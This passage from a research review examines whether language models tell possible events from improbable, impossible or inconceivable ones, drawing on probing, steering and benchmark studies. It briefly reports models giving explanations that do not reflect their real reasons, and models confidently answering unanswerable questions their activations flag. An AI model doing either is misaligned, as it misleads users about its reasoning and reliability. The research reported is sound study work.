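A language model may answer questions about plausibility sensibly but not use the same knowledge when it isn't asked. Karakaş (2026) tested this in *Plausibility as Commonsense Reasoning* with ambiguous Turkish sentences. One is about the bodyguard of a fashion model who ran away from reporters. In Turkish, "who ran away from reporters" comes before both nouns and can describe either person, but fashion models are more likely than their bodyguards to run from the press.

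The test has 40 sentences. In half of them, plausibility favours the person named first in the English translation (here the bodyguard), and in the other half the person named second. The 86 Turkish speakers in the analysis read each sentence and answered a question about who was meant. For the language models, Karakaş instead compared the probabilities of two continuations, one for each reading. The table shows how often the speakers and the models chose the person named first.

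| | Plausibility favours the second person | Plausibility favours the first person | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish speakers | 26.3% | 65.2% | +38.9 points |
| Turkish GPT-2 | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| A Turkish version of DeepSeek-R1-Distill (1.5 billion parameters) | 50% | 60% | +10 points |
| Qwen3 30B | 90% | 70% | −20 points |

People's choices followed plausibility closely. None of the models showed a reliable shift in the right direction, and Qwen3 shifted in the wrong one. Karakaş suggests that models may store the relevant knowledge but fail to combine it with sentence structure. A model with this problem could still score well on common-sense questions, because the relevant knowledge is clear from the question.

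The evidence for this explanation is weak. Two of the models are very small, and Qwen3 was tested on only 20 of the sentences, ten of each kind. With so few, even a shift as large as the human one, from about three in ten to seven in ten, would not have been statistically significant (p = 0.18). A more sensitive comparison of Qwen3's probabilities found a significant effect in the wrong direction (p = 0.027), but this would need to be confirmed with more sentences.

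The human and model results also aren't directly comparable, because the people answered a question and the models did not. Qwen3 is instruction-tuned, so Karakaş could have asked it who ran away. Both readings of every sentence are possible, so the study tests whether models are sensitive to which reading is more plausible, not whether they can rule out impossible ones.

### What changes when a model can reason first

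The largest effect of written reasoning comes from *Same Formulas, Different Semantics* (Andrieu and Sileo, 2026), which used a test in *modal logic*, the formal study of what is necessary and what is possible. Modal logic often describes possibilities as "worlds". One world is *accessible* from another if it counts as possible from there. What follows from a statement depends on the rules for accessibility.

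In one problem, a signal is active and an alarm is sounding in the current world. The question is whether every world accessible from this one has access to some world where both are true. If accessibility always works in both directions, the answer is yes, because each of those worlds has access back to the current one. If instead each world has access to itself and two steps can always be combined into one, the answer is no, because there may be no way back.

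Each problem appears twice with different rules, so that the right answer is yes in one version and no in the other. A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers both versions correctly. A model that ignores the rules will give the same answer to both and score zero, while random guessing would score 25%. In the main set of 160 pairs, each rule goes with "yes" as often as with "no", so a model that linked each rule to one answer without reading the rest of the problem would score 50%.

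Half of the pairs concern the accessibility rules above. The other half concern whether objects can appear or disappear between worlds.

| | Rules about accessibility | Rules about objects | All 160 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.0% | 5.0% | 2.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.2% | 7.5% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 7.5% | 35.0% | 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.8% | 46.2% | 25.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 56.2% | 73.8% | 65.0% |
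| DeepSeek V4 Flash with reasoning | 91.2% | 85.0% | 88.1% |

The models in the first five rows had to answer "yes" or "no" directly. Claude Sonnet 5's score is low partly because at least one of its answers was not a usable "yes" or "no" for more than a quarter of the pairs. It got both answers right in 90% of the remaining pairs.

The last row shows the same DeepSeek model with the same prompts, but allowed to reason before answering, which raised its score from 4.4% to 88.1%. In a separate set of 400 pairs about accessibility, GPT-5.6 Luna rose from 18.2% to 63.7% with a medium amount of reasoning. These results contradict Katzir's claim that more time does not help a language model. They also make it risky to infer what a model cannot do from its immediate answer.

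Reasoning doesn't guarantee a correct answer. The older GPT-4.1 got 30% of 50 pairs right when Andrieu and Sileo asked it to write a short derivation first. In one error, it treated the rule that every world has access to itself as if it allowed two steps to be combined. A written derivation may also fail to show how a model reached its answer. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (Katz, 2026) cites experiments in which models gave convincing explanations that did not reflect the real reasons for their answers. The rise in DeepSeek's score shows that the extra computation changed its answers, but not that every written step was accurate.

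To do well on this test, a model must follow stated rules about possibility, even when they differ from more familiar ones, somewhat as in the experiments with altered laws of physics described below. It doesn't need to know what people, brakes or medications can do. The test also has no tempting wrong word that fits the topic, so we can't tell from the scores whether reasoning would keep a model from choosing a word by association.

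### The test that is still missing

No published study appears to have tested current instruction-tuned or reasoning models on the conflicting-cue sentences. Michaelov and colleagues used only base models, and none of the 2026 studies above compares a related but impossible event with an unrelated but possible one. We therefore cannot infer from the below-chance scores whether a current assistant, when asked, would say that a medication is more likely than a guest to discover a cure.

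The original measurement is hard to repeat on commercial models because it requires the probability of every token in a sentence the researcher chooses, and many companies don't provide these probabilities. Hu and Levy had to leave out ChatGPT and GPT-4 for this reason. OpenAI also stopped providing the probabilities for one of its GPT-3.5 models. Researchers can still get them from models they run themselves, as Leivada and colleagues did with several instruction-tuned models.

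Even with full access to a reasoning model, sentence probability would be an incomplete test. It is measured before the model reasons about the sentence, so it leaves out the process that raised DeepSeek's score in the logic test.

Katz proposes asking the model for a rating and measuring the probability of each possible answer. The researcher gives the model a question and a rating scale, stops just before the answer, and records the surprisal of each number on the scale. The number with the lowest surprisal is the model's rating, and the spread of probability over the other numbers indicates its uncertainty. Katz used this for tasks such as recognising causal statements and figurative language. The method could give separate ratings for possibility and plausibility, but it too requires access to probabilities, and it takes the answer before the model can write out any reasoning.

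Asking a question avoids the problem of access, so anyone with an account could test a commercial model on the sentences. The question would have to be whether the event could happen, not whether it is plausible, because people judge the guest and the medication about equally implausible. The test would need several wordings of each question, and as many possible events as impossible ones to expose a bias towards "yes" or "no". It would also need new sentences, since the existing ones have been public for years and models may have seen them in training. Running it with reasoning on and off would show whether any improvement came from the reasoning or already appeared in the immediate answer.

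## Do models represent possibility internally even when their probabilities mislead?

Researchers who run a model on their own computers can examine its internal activity as well as its output. A language model processes text in layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, called its *activations*, which the next layer takes as input. Each list has 1,024 numbers in the version of BERT that Kauf and colleagues tested and 4,096 in GPT-J. Only the final layer's activations directly determine word probabilities, so the activations could contain a distinction that the probabilities obscure.

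Researchers often look for such distinctions by training a *probe*, a simple program that predicts a label such as "plausible" from the activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds the results. It can compute very little, so if it works on new sentences, the activations must already contain the relevant information in a fairly simple form.

### Plausibility in the middle layers

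Kauf and colleagues trained a separate linear probe for each layer of their models, using the sentences about teachers, laptops, nannies and boys. They kept both versions of each sentence together, in either the training data or the test data. They also trained probes on people's average ratings to find out how well any probe could do on these sentences.

The probes could detect plausibility from the middle layers onward. For pairs in which a person and an object swap roles, they matched the probes based on human ratings, in some models by the middle layers. For pairs with two people, they rose above chance later and mostly did worse than the ratings-based probes. The gap between impossible and unlikely events therefore appears in the models' internal states as well as in their probabilities.

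A probe trained only on sentences like "The laptop bought the teacher" was almost perfect on other sentences of that kind, but much worse on sentences like "The boy tutored the nanny". A probe trained on the nanny sentences did about equally well on both kinds. This makes sense if the first probe had learned to detect animacy violations, which don't occur in the nanny sentences. The second probe had no such violations to learn from, so it had to use something more general.

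Probes trained on active sentences also did much worse on passive ones, and in early layers they scored below chance. They may have learned which noun usually comes first in a plausible sentence, which is misleading in the passive because the nouns swap places. Probes trained on both active and passive sentences didn't have this problem. The later layers therefore contain information about plausibility that doesn't depend on word order, but a probe can learn a more superficial cue if its training sentences allow it.

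### Finding a direction in the activations

Kauf and colleagues used probes only to compare odd events with ordinary ones. Lepori and colleagues looked for distinctions between all four modal categories, including between improbable and impossible events.

Their method treats a list of activations as the coordinates of a point. Two numbers give a point on a flat page, and 4,096 numbers give a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. If the sentences from one category tend to lie to one side of those from another, there is a direction that leads from one group to the other. Lepori and colleagues call it a *modal difference vector* and calculate it as follows:

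1. Take minimal pairs from two categories, such as "Someone chilled a drink using snow" (improbable) and the same sentence with "yesterday" (inconceivable).
2. Run each sentence through the model separately and record the activations at the final full stop, where the model has processed the whole sentence.
3. Subtract the activations of the second sentence from those of the first.
4. Average these differences over all the pairs.

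If h(x) stands for the activations at the full stop of sentence x, and there are n pairs of sentences aᵢ and bᵢ, the vector is:

v = (1/n) × Σ [h(aᵢ) − h(bᵢ)]

The method classifies a new pair by multiplying each sentence's activations by the matching numbers in v and adding the products. The sum, h(x) · v, measures how far the sentence lies in the direction of v. The sentence with the larger sum goes into the first category.

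Here is an example with only two activations per sentence. The numbers are invented.

| Pair | Improbable version | Inconceivable version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone chilled a drink using snow / yesterday | (5, 3) | (2, 1) | (3, 2) |
| Someone cleaned the floor with a hat / a Tuesday | (4, 1) | (1, 3) | (3, −2) |
| Average | | | (3, 0) |

The first number falls by 3 in both pairs, while the changes in the second number cancel out. The vector is therefore (3, 0).

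Suppose that the sentence in which a guest discovers a cure has activations (4, 1), and the version with "medication" has (2, 5). The sums are 4 × 3 + 1 × 0 = 12 for the guest and 2 × 3 + 5 × 0 = 6 for the medication, so the vector correctly picks out the guest sentence as the improbable one. If the second number measured how well the words fit the topic, and the model's probabilities depended on the sum of both numbers, "medication" would score higher, with 7 against 5. A model's probabilities could therefore rank the two sentences wrongly even when its activations separate them correctly.

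In a real model, the researcher also has to choose a layer. Lepori and colleagues divided their pairs into five parts, calculated the vector from four and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until each part had served once as the test. They chose the layer with the best results and recalculated the vector there from all the pairs. They did this separately for each of the six combinations of two categories, so each model has six vectors rather than a single direction for possibility.

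This procedure uses sentences that researchers have labelled, whereas sentence probability needs no labels. The labels give the vectors an advantage, so the results on sentences from other experiments are the important ones.

### Results on new kinds of sentence

Lepori and colleagues calculated the vectors from Hu and colleagues' phrases. The phrases for impossible events describe things that break laws of physics, and those for inconceivable events use an abstract noun where the verb needs something concrete, such as baking a cake inside a sigh.

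The test sentences came from three other sources. One was Goulding and colleagues' 2024 study of how children and adults judge possibility, which includes biological impossibilities such as being born with two wings. The other two were Vega-Mendoza and colleagues' sentences and Kauf and colleagues' role swaps, where the inconceivable events are animacy violations. A vector that detected only broken laws of physics, or only abstract nouns, should do badly on these sentences.

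For comparison, Lepori and colleagues classified the same pairs by sentence probability, by randomly chosen directions, and by *principal components*, which are the directions along which a set of points varies the most. They calculated the first three principal components for each layer from the activations of Wikipedia sentences, then selected the one that best separated Hu and colleagues' phrases.

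The researchers tested eleven models from the GPT-2, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 2 families. In the five models with at least 2 billion parameters, the vectors matched or beat sentence probability on every comparison, sometimes by a wide margin. According to Brown University's *Do AI language models ‘understand’ the real world?* (2026), the vectors separated improbable events from impossible ones, one of the hardest distinctions, with about 85% accuracy.

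The six smaller models did worse. Their sentence probabilities separated probable events from inconceivable ones more accurately than their vectors did. Lepori and colleagues take this to mean that these models have no single direction that covers both misplaced abstract nouns and animacy violations. Better training, as well as size, could explain part of the difference between the smaller and larger models, because four of the six smaller models are versions of GPT-2, from 2019, while all five larger models date from 2024.

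On Hu and colleagues' phrases, models first separated inconceivable events from the rest, then probable from impossible ones, then probable from improbable ones, and finally improbable from impossible ones. The order was the same whether Lepori and colleagues compared small models with large ones, early layers with late ones, or saved copies of OLMo 2 7B from different points in training.

Children also have trouble separating the improbable from the impossible. But this doesn't show that children and models learn the same way, since any learner would probably find the most similar categories hardest to tell apart. Hu and colleagues had found the same order in surprisal during training. The internal distinctions improved with model size, although surprisal changed little.

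### Events that people disagree about

In the tests so far, the researchers decided which category was correct. Lepori and colleagues also tested whether the vectors could predict how a group of people would divide when classifying a particular event.

Lepori and colleagues measured where each sentence lay along three of the vectors: probable to improbable, improbable to impossible, and impossible to inconceivable. They used these three numbers in a statistical model to predict the share of people who chose each category. To predict the answers for one event, they fitted the model to the human answers for all the others. They fitted a second model in the same way, using sentence probability instead.

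The table shows some results for Gemma 2 9B on events from Goulding and colleagues' study. Each figure is the actual or predicted share of adults who call the event possible.

| Someone is about to … | People | Predicted from the vectors | Predicted from sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean a car | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| clean a road | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.62 |
| clean a cloud | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.57 |
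| stay awake for 5 hours | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.59 |
| stay awake for 5 days | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| stay awake for 5 years | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.60 |

The predictions from the vectors follow people's answers closely, even for staying awake for five days, on which people were almost evenly divided. The predictions from sentence probability hardly vary. Lepori and colleagues chose these examples as illustrations, but the vectors also predicted people's answers better than the alternatives did across all three sets of human answers.

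The statistical model learned from human answers how to convert Gemma's activations into percentages, so the figure of 0.09 for cleaning a cloud is not Gemma's own estimate. The comparison also puts sentence probability at a disadvantage. It provides one number per sentence instead of three, and it is used here to compare sentences with different words and subjects, where it is known to be unreliable. The number of measurements can't fully explain the three vectors' advantage, though, because three principal components or three random directions also did worse than the vectors.

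### When the related word makes the event impossible

The conflicting-cue sentences, such as the pair in which a traveler or a microscope funds scientific research, give the most direct comparison with the below-chance scores. The vectors reliably identified the possible event in these sentences, even though the models assigned a higher probability to the impossible one.

This result rules out the explanation that the vectors just measure sentence probability, because they would then go wrong on the microscope sentence too. That explanation was plausible because activations do contain information about probability. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026), which tests whether activations reveal if a sentence is grammatical, finds that a simple linear method can estimate a text's probability from them moderately well.

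However, principal components, which are directions along which ordinary text varies a lot, also did well on these sentences. They were not built from examples of possible and impossible events, so separating the traveler example from the microscope example does not require a direction specific to possibility.

Lepori and colleagues don't establish what the successful components measure, but an obvious possibility is that they distinguish people from objects. The possible word in these pairs always names a person and the impossible one an object, and a principal component of ordinary text could easily reflect that difference. The word also comes just before the full stop where the activations are recorded.

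A component that favoured sentences ending in a person would fail on the pair "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher", because the sensible version ends in an object. The principal components did poorly on role swaps like this one, while sentence probability did well. Only the modal difference vectors succeeded on both sets of sentences.

That is better evidence for the vectors. However, Lepori and colleagues used a different vector for each set, because the conflicting-cue pairs contrast an improbable event with an inconceivable one, while the role swaps contrast a probable event with an inconceivable one. The two successes therefore don't show that one direction can handle both. Still, both vectors came from phrases in which the senseless word is abstract, like "yesterday", whereas microscopes and laptops are concrete, so a vector that only detected abstract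 nouns would not have helped.

Neither test concerns events that break the laws of nature. The vector for improbable and impossible events, which bears most directly on physical possibility, has not been tested on sentences in which the impossible word is also the more closely related one.

### What the vectors might be measuring

A vector can separate two categories because of any property that differs between them. To find out which properties matter, Lepori and colleagues compared sentences' positions along three of the vectors with people's ratings of the same sentences. In some of the ratings, people judged how likely Hu and colleagues' events were. Others came from a collection of 2,000 short sentences that people had rated for how easy they were to picture, whether they made sense, whether they were grammatical, and several other qualities.

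The vector from probable to improbable events mainly tracked how likely people thought an event was. The vector from improbable to impossible events was harder to interpret because it correlated with likelihood but also with how easy the sentence was to imagine, whether it made sense and whether it was grammatical.

The correlation with grammaticality is a concern, because all of Hu and colleagues' phrases are meant to be grammatical. The vector may measure some general oddness that bad grammar and impossible events share. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) provides some evidence that a model's activations can indicate whether a sentence is grammatical largely independently of whether it is plausible. Probes for grammaticality trained on plausible sentences were on average only 1.06 percentage points less accurate on implausible ones. This doesn't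 show that the improbable-to-impossible vector is equally independent of grammar, since that vector came from different sentences and a different method.

The vector from impossible to inconceivable events correlated mainly with how easy a sentence is to imagine and how much it brings to mind physical objects and places. Lepori and colleagues suggest that people, too, might use imagination to tell the two apart. A simpler possible explanation for the models is that the vector largely reflects how concrete the nouns are, since the inconceivable phrases contain words like "sigh" and "yesterday", which are harder to picture than "freezer" or "fire".

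In Brown University's summary, Lepori says the work shows that models "have encoded something like the causal constraints of the real world". The vectors show that models distinguish events that break such constraints from events that don't, but not that models represent the constraints themselves, such as the fact that fire heats things. Lepori and colleagues propose testing whether they do with sentences that break different physical principles in a controlled way.

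### Contradictions and paradoxes in Gemma 3

An event can also be impossible because its description contradicts itself, which none of these sentences test. *When Language Describes the Impossible* (Lee, 2026) studied such cases in Gemma 3 4B, an instruction-tuned model from Google. The study began with 17 philosophical examples, including a figure that is both a perfect square and a perfect circle, the sentence "This sentence is false", and a ship that is said to be the same ship after every plank has been replaced. Each example had three rewordings and a coherent counterpart, such as "A square is drawn inside a circle", making 85 statements in total.

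Gemma labeled each of the 85 statements as coherent, a contradiction, a paradox or underdetermined (raising a real question without contradicting itself). It gave the intended label to 47 (55.3%). It labeled 58 as paradoxes, including 12 of the 24 contradictions and 8 of the 17 coherent statements.

Lee also trained linear probes to separate the coherent statements from all the others, using activations from just before Gemma began to answer. The best probe, at layer 18 of 34, had a *balanced accuracy* of 0.79. This is the average of its accuracy on the coherent statements and on the rest, so guessing would score 0.50. Lee tested each probe on examples that were not in its training data in any wording. Programs that used only the length of a statement or the words and letters in it scored no higher than 0.54.

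Gemma's own answers, reduced to the same two groups, had a balanced accuracy of 0.67, so the activations seem to contain more information about coherence than the answers do. However, the comparison favours the probe, because it learned from labelled examples of this distinction, while Gemma had only a short instruction.

The probe could have picked up some difference between the two groups other than coherence, because every coherent statement in the set was written as a counterpart to a problematic one. This is the main confound, although the low scores of the programs based on length and wording make it less likely. The result is very uncertain because it comes from only one model and 17 original examples. "Coherent" is also a much looser category than "possible". The ship with new planks could exist, but it counts as non-coherent here because the statement about its identity is open to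 dispute.

### Information that a model contains and information that it uses

A successful probe shows that a researcher can extract some information from a model's activations, but not that the information affects what the model does next. The model may have produced it as a by-product of other processing, and later layers may not use it.

This distinction is especially important because Lepori and colleagues' vectors use activations from the full stop. Nothing a left-to-right model computes there can change the probability it has already given to "microscope". A model could therefore give the impossible word too high a probability and then, one token later, have activations that mark the sentence as odd.

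To find out whether a model uses some information, researchers can change the activations and see whether the output changes. In *steering*, they add a vector to the activations while the model is writing. Lepori and colleagues did this with Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. They wrote 30 unfinished sentences and had the models complete them, either normally or after adding five times one of the vectors. These are some of Gemma's completions of "Someone fed the child with a":

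| Vector | Completions |
|---|---|
| None | spoon, bottle of milk, knife |
| Towards improbable | pizza, bowl of soup, baby bottle |
| Towards impossible | new song, video game, snake |
| Towards inconceivable | smile, team, good thing |

The unsteered models found the steered completions more surprising, and their surprisal rose in the expected order, from improbable to impossible to inconceivable.

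Many individual completions did not fit the kind of event they were steered towards. When Lepori and colleagues steered Llama towards inconceivable events, one completion still described someone hitting a ball with a bat. When they steered Gemma towards impossible events, one completion suggested measuring furniture with a laser, which works well. Other completions were fragments such as "3" or "French".

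The rise in surprisal is also weak evidence, because any large disturbance to a model's activations can make its output stranger. Lepori and colleagues compared the steered model with the unsteered one, but not with a model steered by a random vector of the same size. They also don't describe adjusting for the vectors' lengths, and a longer vector would disturb the model more. Nobody rated whether the completions belonged to the intended categories. Lepori and colleagues call the evidence preliminary.

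The test also doesn't show whether these vectors affect a model's choice between "traveler" and "microscope". To find out, researchers would have to add or remove the relevant direction before the model reaches the critical word, then measure the two probabilities again.

There is stronger evidence that models use a related kind of information, the plausibility of a conclusion, when they should ignore it. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, asked ten instruction-tuned models whether a conclusion followed from two premises. In one argument, the premises are that all canines are cats and all canines are dogs, and the conclusion is that some dogs are cats. The conclusion is false but follows from the premises. When Qwen2.5 32B answered immediately, it accepted every valid argument with a true conclusion but only 61%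 of those with a false one. When it wrote out its reasoning first, it accepted 93% of the valid arguments with false conclusions.

Bertolazzi and colleagues calculated one vector for whether a model judged a statement to be true, which they call plausibility, and another for whether it judged an argument to be valid. The two vectors pointed in similar directions, and adding the plausibility vector could change a model's judgment of validity. Models whose vectors were more alike also tended to confuse truth with validity more often. However, "plausible" here refers to simple facts about categories, such as whether some dogs are cats, not to whether an event could happen.

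In other cases, a model may fail to act on information that its activations contain. Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, gave models mathematics and programming questions that have no valid answer. For instance, the cotangent of −540° is undefined, but a model may confidently answer that it is 0. In eleven instruction-tuned models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, a single direction in the activations separated such questions from answerable ones before the model had written anything. It correctly ranked a randomly chosen pair, one answerable and one unanswerable, about 94% of the time.

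To investigate why the models answer anyway, Du and Hu compared the direction with the one that earlier research had linked to refusing harmful requests. The average similarity was only 0.087, on a scale where 1 means two directions are identical and 0 means they have nothing in common. They conclude that the models register the problem, but that their learned mechanism for refusing requests doesn't respond to it. Models might have other ways of declining to answer, which the study didn't measure.

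Steering supports the first part of this conclusion. When Du and Hu added the direction to Mistral 7B's activations, the share of valid programming questions that the model treated as invalid rose from 2% at the lowest strength to 35% at the highest. Random directions had almost no effect, a comparison that Lepori and colleagues' steering test lacked. The effect was less consistent in the other three models, and language models helped label the answers, with a human checking only the uncertain ones. The invalid questions break the formal rules of mathematics or a programming language, so the finding may not apply to events that are impossible because of what people and objects can do.

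## Do the findings carry over to physical and causal reasoning?

A brake can't write a parking ticket because writing one takes a person. Baking a cake inside a freezer is impossible because baking needs heat and a freezer removes it. Everything in the freezer example suits its role, since a person does the baking, people bake cakes, and a cake fits in a freezer.

A model can avoid the error in the brake example by learning where nouns for people usually occur. That pattern doesn't help with the freezer example, where the model has to connect what baking requires with what freezers do. Most of the tests so far used animacy violations. Hu and colleagues also used phrases about broken laws of nature, but for these, word association and physics often led to the same answer.

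Physical possibility also depends more on the situation. Whether a piano can be on someone's left depends on where it stood and which way the person turned, not on general facts about pianos. Some tests of physical reasoning therefore keep the same sentence and change the circumstances around it.

### The same sentence in two situations

Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues (2024), in *Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)*, built a test of this kind with 4,374 items. They wanted to avoid sentences that a model could rank from memory. For example, text describes foxes chasing rabbits more often than the reverse, so a model might prefer the ordinary version without reasoning about either animal.

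Each item combines two contexts with two target sentences. In one item, a piano is in front of Ali, who then turns either left or right:

| | The piano is right of Ali. | The piano is left of Ali. |
|---|---|---|
| Ali turns left. | fits | doesn't fit |
| Ali turns right. | doesn't fit | fits |

Ivanova and colleagues compare the probability of the same target after each context. A model gets the item fully right if it meets both of these conditions:

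P(right of Ali | turns left) > P(right of Ali | turns right)

P(left of Ali | turns right) > P(left of Ali | turns left)

Here is an example with invented probabilities:

| Target | After "turns left" | After "turns right" |
|---|---|---|
| The piano is right of Ali. | 0.020 | 0.018 |
| The piano is left of Ali. | 0.008 | 0.010 |

This imaginary model gives "right of Ali" the higher probability whichever way Ali turns, perhaps because the word "right" is more common. EWoK compares each target's probability across the two contexts, along each row, so the effect of the word's frequency cancels out. The model gets full marks because both probabilities change in the correct direction. If the test compared the two targets within each context, the model would be wrong whenever Ali turned right.

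The design doesn't remove association between a context and a target. A model that just predicts "left" after "left" will fail both comparisons in the piano item. In another item, someone can or cannot see through an object, and the targets describe it as "transparent" or "opaque". Association between "see through" and "transparent" helps a model on that item.

To estimate the role of association, Ivanova and colleagues ran a program that adds up numerical representations of the words in each sentence and ignores their order. It scored 0.39, where guessing would score 0.50. Some of the shortfall may come from items whose two contexts differ only in word order, which the program can't detect. Even so, its scores on different parts of the test predicted the language models' scores but not people's, so the models probably relied on association to some extent.

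### Results by domain

Ivanova and colleagues tested 20 open models with 1.3 to 70 billion parameters, some of them instruction-tuned. People scored 0.95 overall, and the best model, Falcon 40B Instruct, scored 0.80. The table shows the results for all the physical and spatial domains, with one social domain for comparison.

| Domain | Example of what the model must connect | Average model | Best model | People |
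|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social interactions | being polite or rude / respecting or insulting someone | 0.859 | 0.945 | 1.000 |
| Material dynamics | fabric or liquid / something one can fold or pour | 0.816 | 0.885 | 0.911 |
| Physical dynamics | a speck on a ball rotates or doesn't / the ball rolls or slides | 0.706 | 0.920 | 0.833 |
| Physical interactions | dropping or lifting an object / its movement towards or away from the ground | 0.672 | 0.759 | 0.910 |
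| Material properties | seeing through an object or not / transparent or opaque | 0.669 | 0.755 | 0.921 |
| Physical relations | which object takes up more space / which is bigger | 0.627 | 0.723 | 0.886 |
| Spatial relations | which object is to the left / which is to the right | 0.615 | 0.749 | 0.958 |

Guessing alone scores 0.50, so the lower scores overstate how well the models do. A model that reliably answered 23% of the spatial items and guessed on the rest would score 0.615, the average. The best model's score of 0.749 corresponds to reliably answering half of the items, and the human score corresponds to 92%.

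Spatial relations and physical relations were also the only two of the eleven domains in which the models did not score significantly above chance after controlling for word frequency, sentence length and type of contrast. The wording of the items therefore doesn't fully explain why these domains were hard.

A small Microsoft model called phi-1.5 did better than people on physical dynamics, but that domain has only 75 items, and human accuracy on it was low. People also made mistakes in other domains. For example, if a bakery is north of Chao and Chao turns around, the bakery is still north of Chao, but participants often accepted a sentence that put it to the south. Ivanova and colleagues therefore scored both people and models against the intended answers.

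The test also has five versions with different names and objects, which shouldn't affect the answers. Human scores varied by no more than 0.02 between versions, while the scores of two phi models varied by 0.07. Small differences between models may therefore reflect the choice of names and objects.

As in other comparisons from that period, asking the models questions gave lower scores than measuring probabilities in nearly every case. Some models gave every combination of context and target the same rating, but still scored near 0.50 because the scoring rule awarded half a point for ties. When Ivanova and colleagues counted a comparison as correct only if the ratings differed in the right direction, MPT 7B scored 2% and the best model, Llama 3 70B, scored 59%.

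The journal version, *Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)* (Ivanova et al., 2025), again reports results for 20 open models with at most 70 billion parameters. Its scores show what open models could do around 2024, and other tests give a better idea of newer models.

### Spatial reasoning in newer models

The best models now answer many spatial questions correctly. On an 80-question test described in Snap's *Measuring Spatial Intelligence in LLMs*, GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 93.8%. Nine of the sixteen models correctly answered every question about how things are arranged relative to one another.

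Snorkel AI's *Snorkel Spatial* tests models with problems on a two-dimensional grid. GPT-5.4 scored 99% and the older o3 scored 77%. Six other models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored between 14.5% and 15.5%. Scores this close together suggest that the six were near a floor, either guessing or giving unusable answers.

Both companies scored the models' stated answers, so these percentages are not directly comparable with EWoK's. But they make it unlikely that the EWoK average of 0.615 reflects how well a leading assistant answers spatial questions.

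*QSTRBench* (2026) tests possibility more directly, with 33 models. Some questions give the relations between A and B and between B and C, and the model must list every relation that could hold between A and C. Suppose region A lies inside region B, and B partly overlaps region C. Then A could be apart from C, overlap it or lie inside it, but could not contain it. A model can err by leaving out a possible relation, such as "apart", or by including an impossible one, such as "contains".

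On these questions, 28 of the 33 models left out possible relations more often than they added impossible ones. Among the six best models overall, only Grok 4 did so, while the other five more often added impossible relations. A single accuracy figure would not distinguish these two kinds of error, which have different consequences for anyone who relies on the answer.

Word association remains a concern for models that also take images. *SpatialChain* (2026) reports that Claude 4.6 was right on 76% of questions where the answer was "left of", 83% where it was "right of" and 93% where it was "in front of". The suggested reason is that word co-occurrence helps more with "in front of". For instance, a car is more often in front of a house than behind it, but is as likely to be on its left as on its right. Accuracy was perfect for "behind" and "next to", but there were only three and eight examples,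 too few to draw firm conclusions.

A model can also score above 50% by giving a standard answer whatever the scene. *Do LiDAR Language Models Really Understand Spatio-temporal Relationships?* (2026) tested models that answer questions about laser scans of their surroundings. In 348 pairs, the question was worded identically but the two scenes required opposite answers. One model, B4DL, got 53.3% of the individual questions right, but got both answers in a pair right only 43 times (12%). Random guessing would get both right in 25% of pairs.

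For most pairs, B4DL gave the same answer to both halves. B4DL and the second model in the study also answered "no" to every question about whether something was moving left or right. Both are specialised systems, so their scores don't apply to general assistants. But the result shows why a test of physical reasoning should report how often a model gets both halves of a pair right, a figure that EWoK's half points hide.

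### Following a premise that is false

Causal reasoning often requires working out what would follow if something were different. A *counterfactual conditional* is a sentence that states a consequence of a premise that is false in the real world, as in "If cats were vegetarians, cats would love cabbages".

Li, Yu and Ettinger (2023), in *Counterfactual reasoning*, tested whether five models could follow such premises. They adapted sentences from reading experiments and generated 10,720 more. One item begins "If cats were vegetarians, people would love them" and then says what families would feed cats. The test compares the probabilities a model gives to "fish", the usual answer, and "cabbages", the answer that fits the premise.

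A model could choose "cabbages" without imagining that world, because "vegetarians" is associated with vegetables. To check for this, Li and colleagues kept the premise but wrote the next sentence in the present tense, starting with "In reality". The right answer is then "fish" again, although the word "vegetarians" is still there.

The table shows how often each model gave the "cabbages" type of ending the higher probability in the generated items.

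| | If cats were vegetarians … families would feed cats with | If cats were vegetarians … In reality, families feed cats with | No context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | cabbages | fish | fish |
| GPT-3 | 71.3% | 28.0% | 14.7% |
| MPNet | 66.9% | 58.1% | 36.6% |
| RoBERTa | 61.4% | 57.3% | 47.2% |
| GPT-2 | 53.7% | 51.9% | 31.5% |
| BERT | 34.2% | 39.4% | 35.2% |

MPNet nearly matches GPT-3 in the left-hand column, but it still chose cabbages in 58% of items after "In reality", so most of its apparent success came from the word "vegetarians". GPT-3 mostly returned to fish, but it chose cabbages nearly twice as often as with no context, so the misleading word still had some effect.

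GPT-3's advantage was smaller in the sentences from the original reading experiments, where "In reality" lowered how often it chose the counterfactual ending only from 68.8% to 56.2%. Li and colleagues suggest that the generated sentences may have been easier for GPT-3 because the misleading word was further from the answer. *Counterfactual reasoning* (2022), an earlier version of the paper, also reported that most models largely followed misleading words.

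In another experiment, Li and colleagues removed the influence of both the misleading word and prior knowledge about cats. They replaced "cats" with "the pets", which could eat anything, and compared two openings. "Because the pets are vegetarians" implies that people feed them cabbages. "If the pets were vegetarians", followed by "In fact", implies that they are not vegetarians, so fish is the better answer. Both openings contain "vegetarians", so any difference in a model's answers must come from the rest of the wording.

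GPT-3 chose fish in 47.6% of the generated items after "If" and 32.2% after "Because", so its remaining sensitivity to the counterfactual was about 15 percentage points. For the other four models, the difference was between 0 and 9 points. With no opening, GPT-3 chose fish 73.8% of the time. Mentioning vegetarians therefore made GPT-3 much less likely to choose fish, even when the grammar implied that the pets were not vegetarians.

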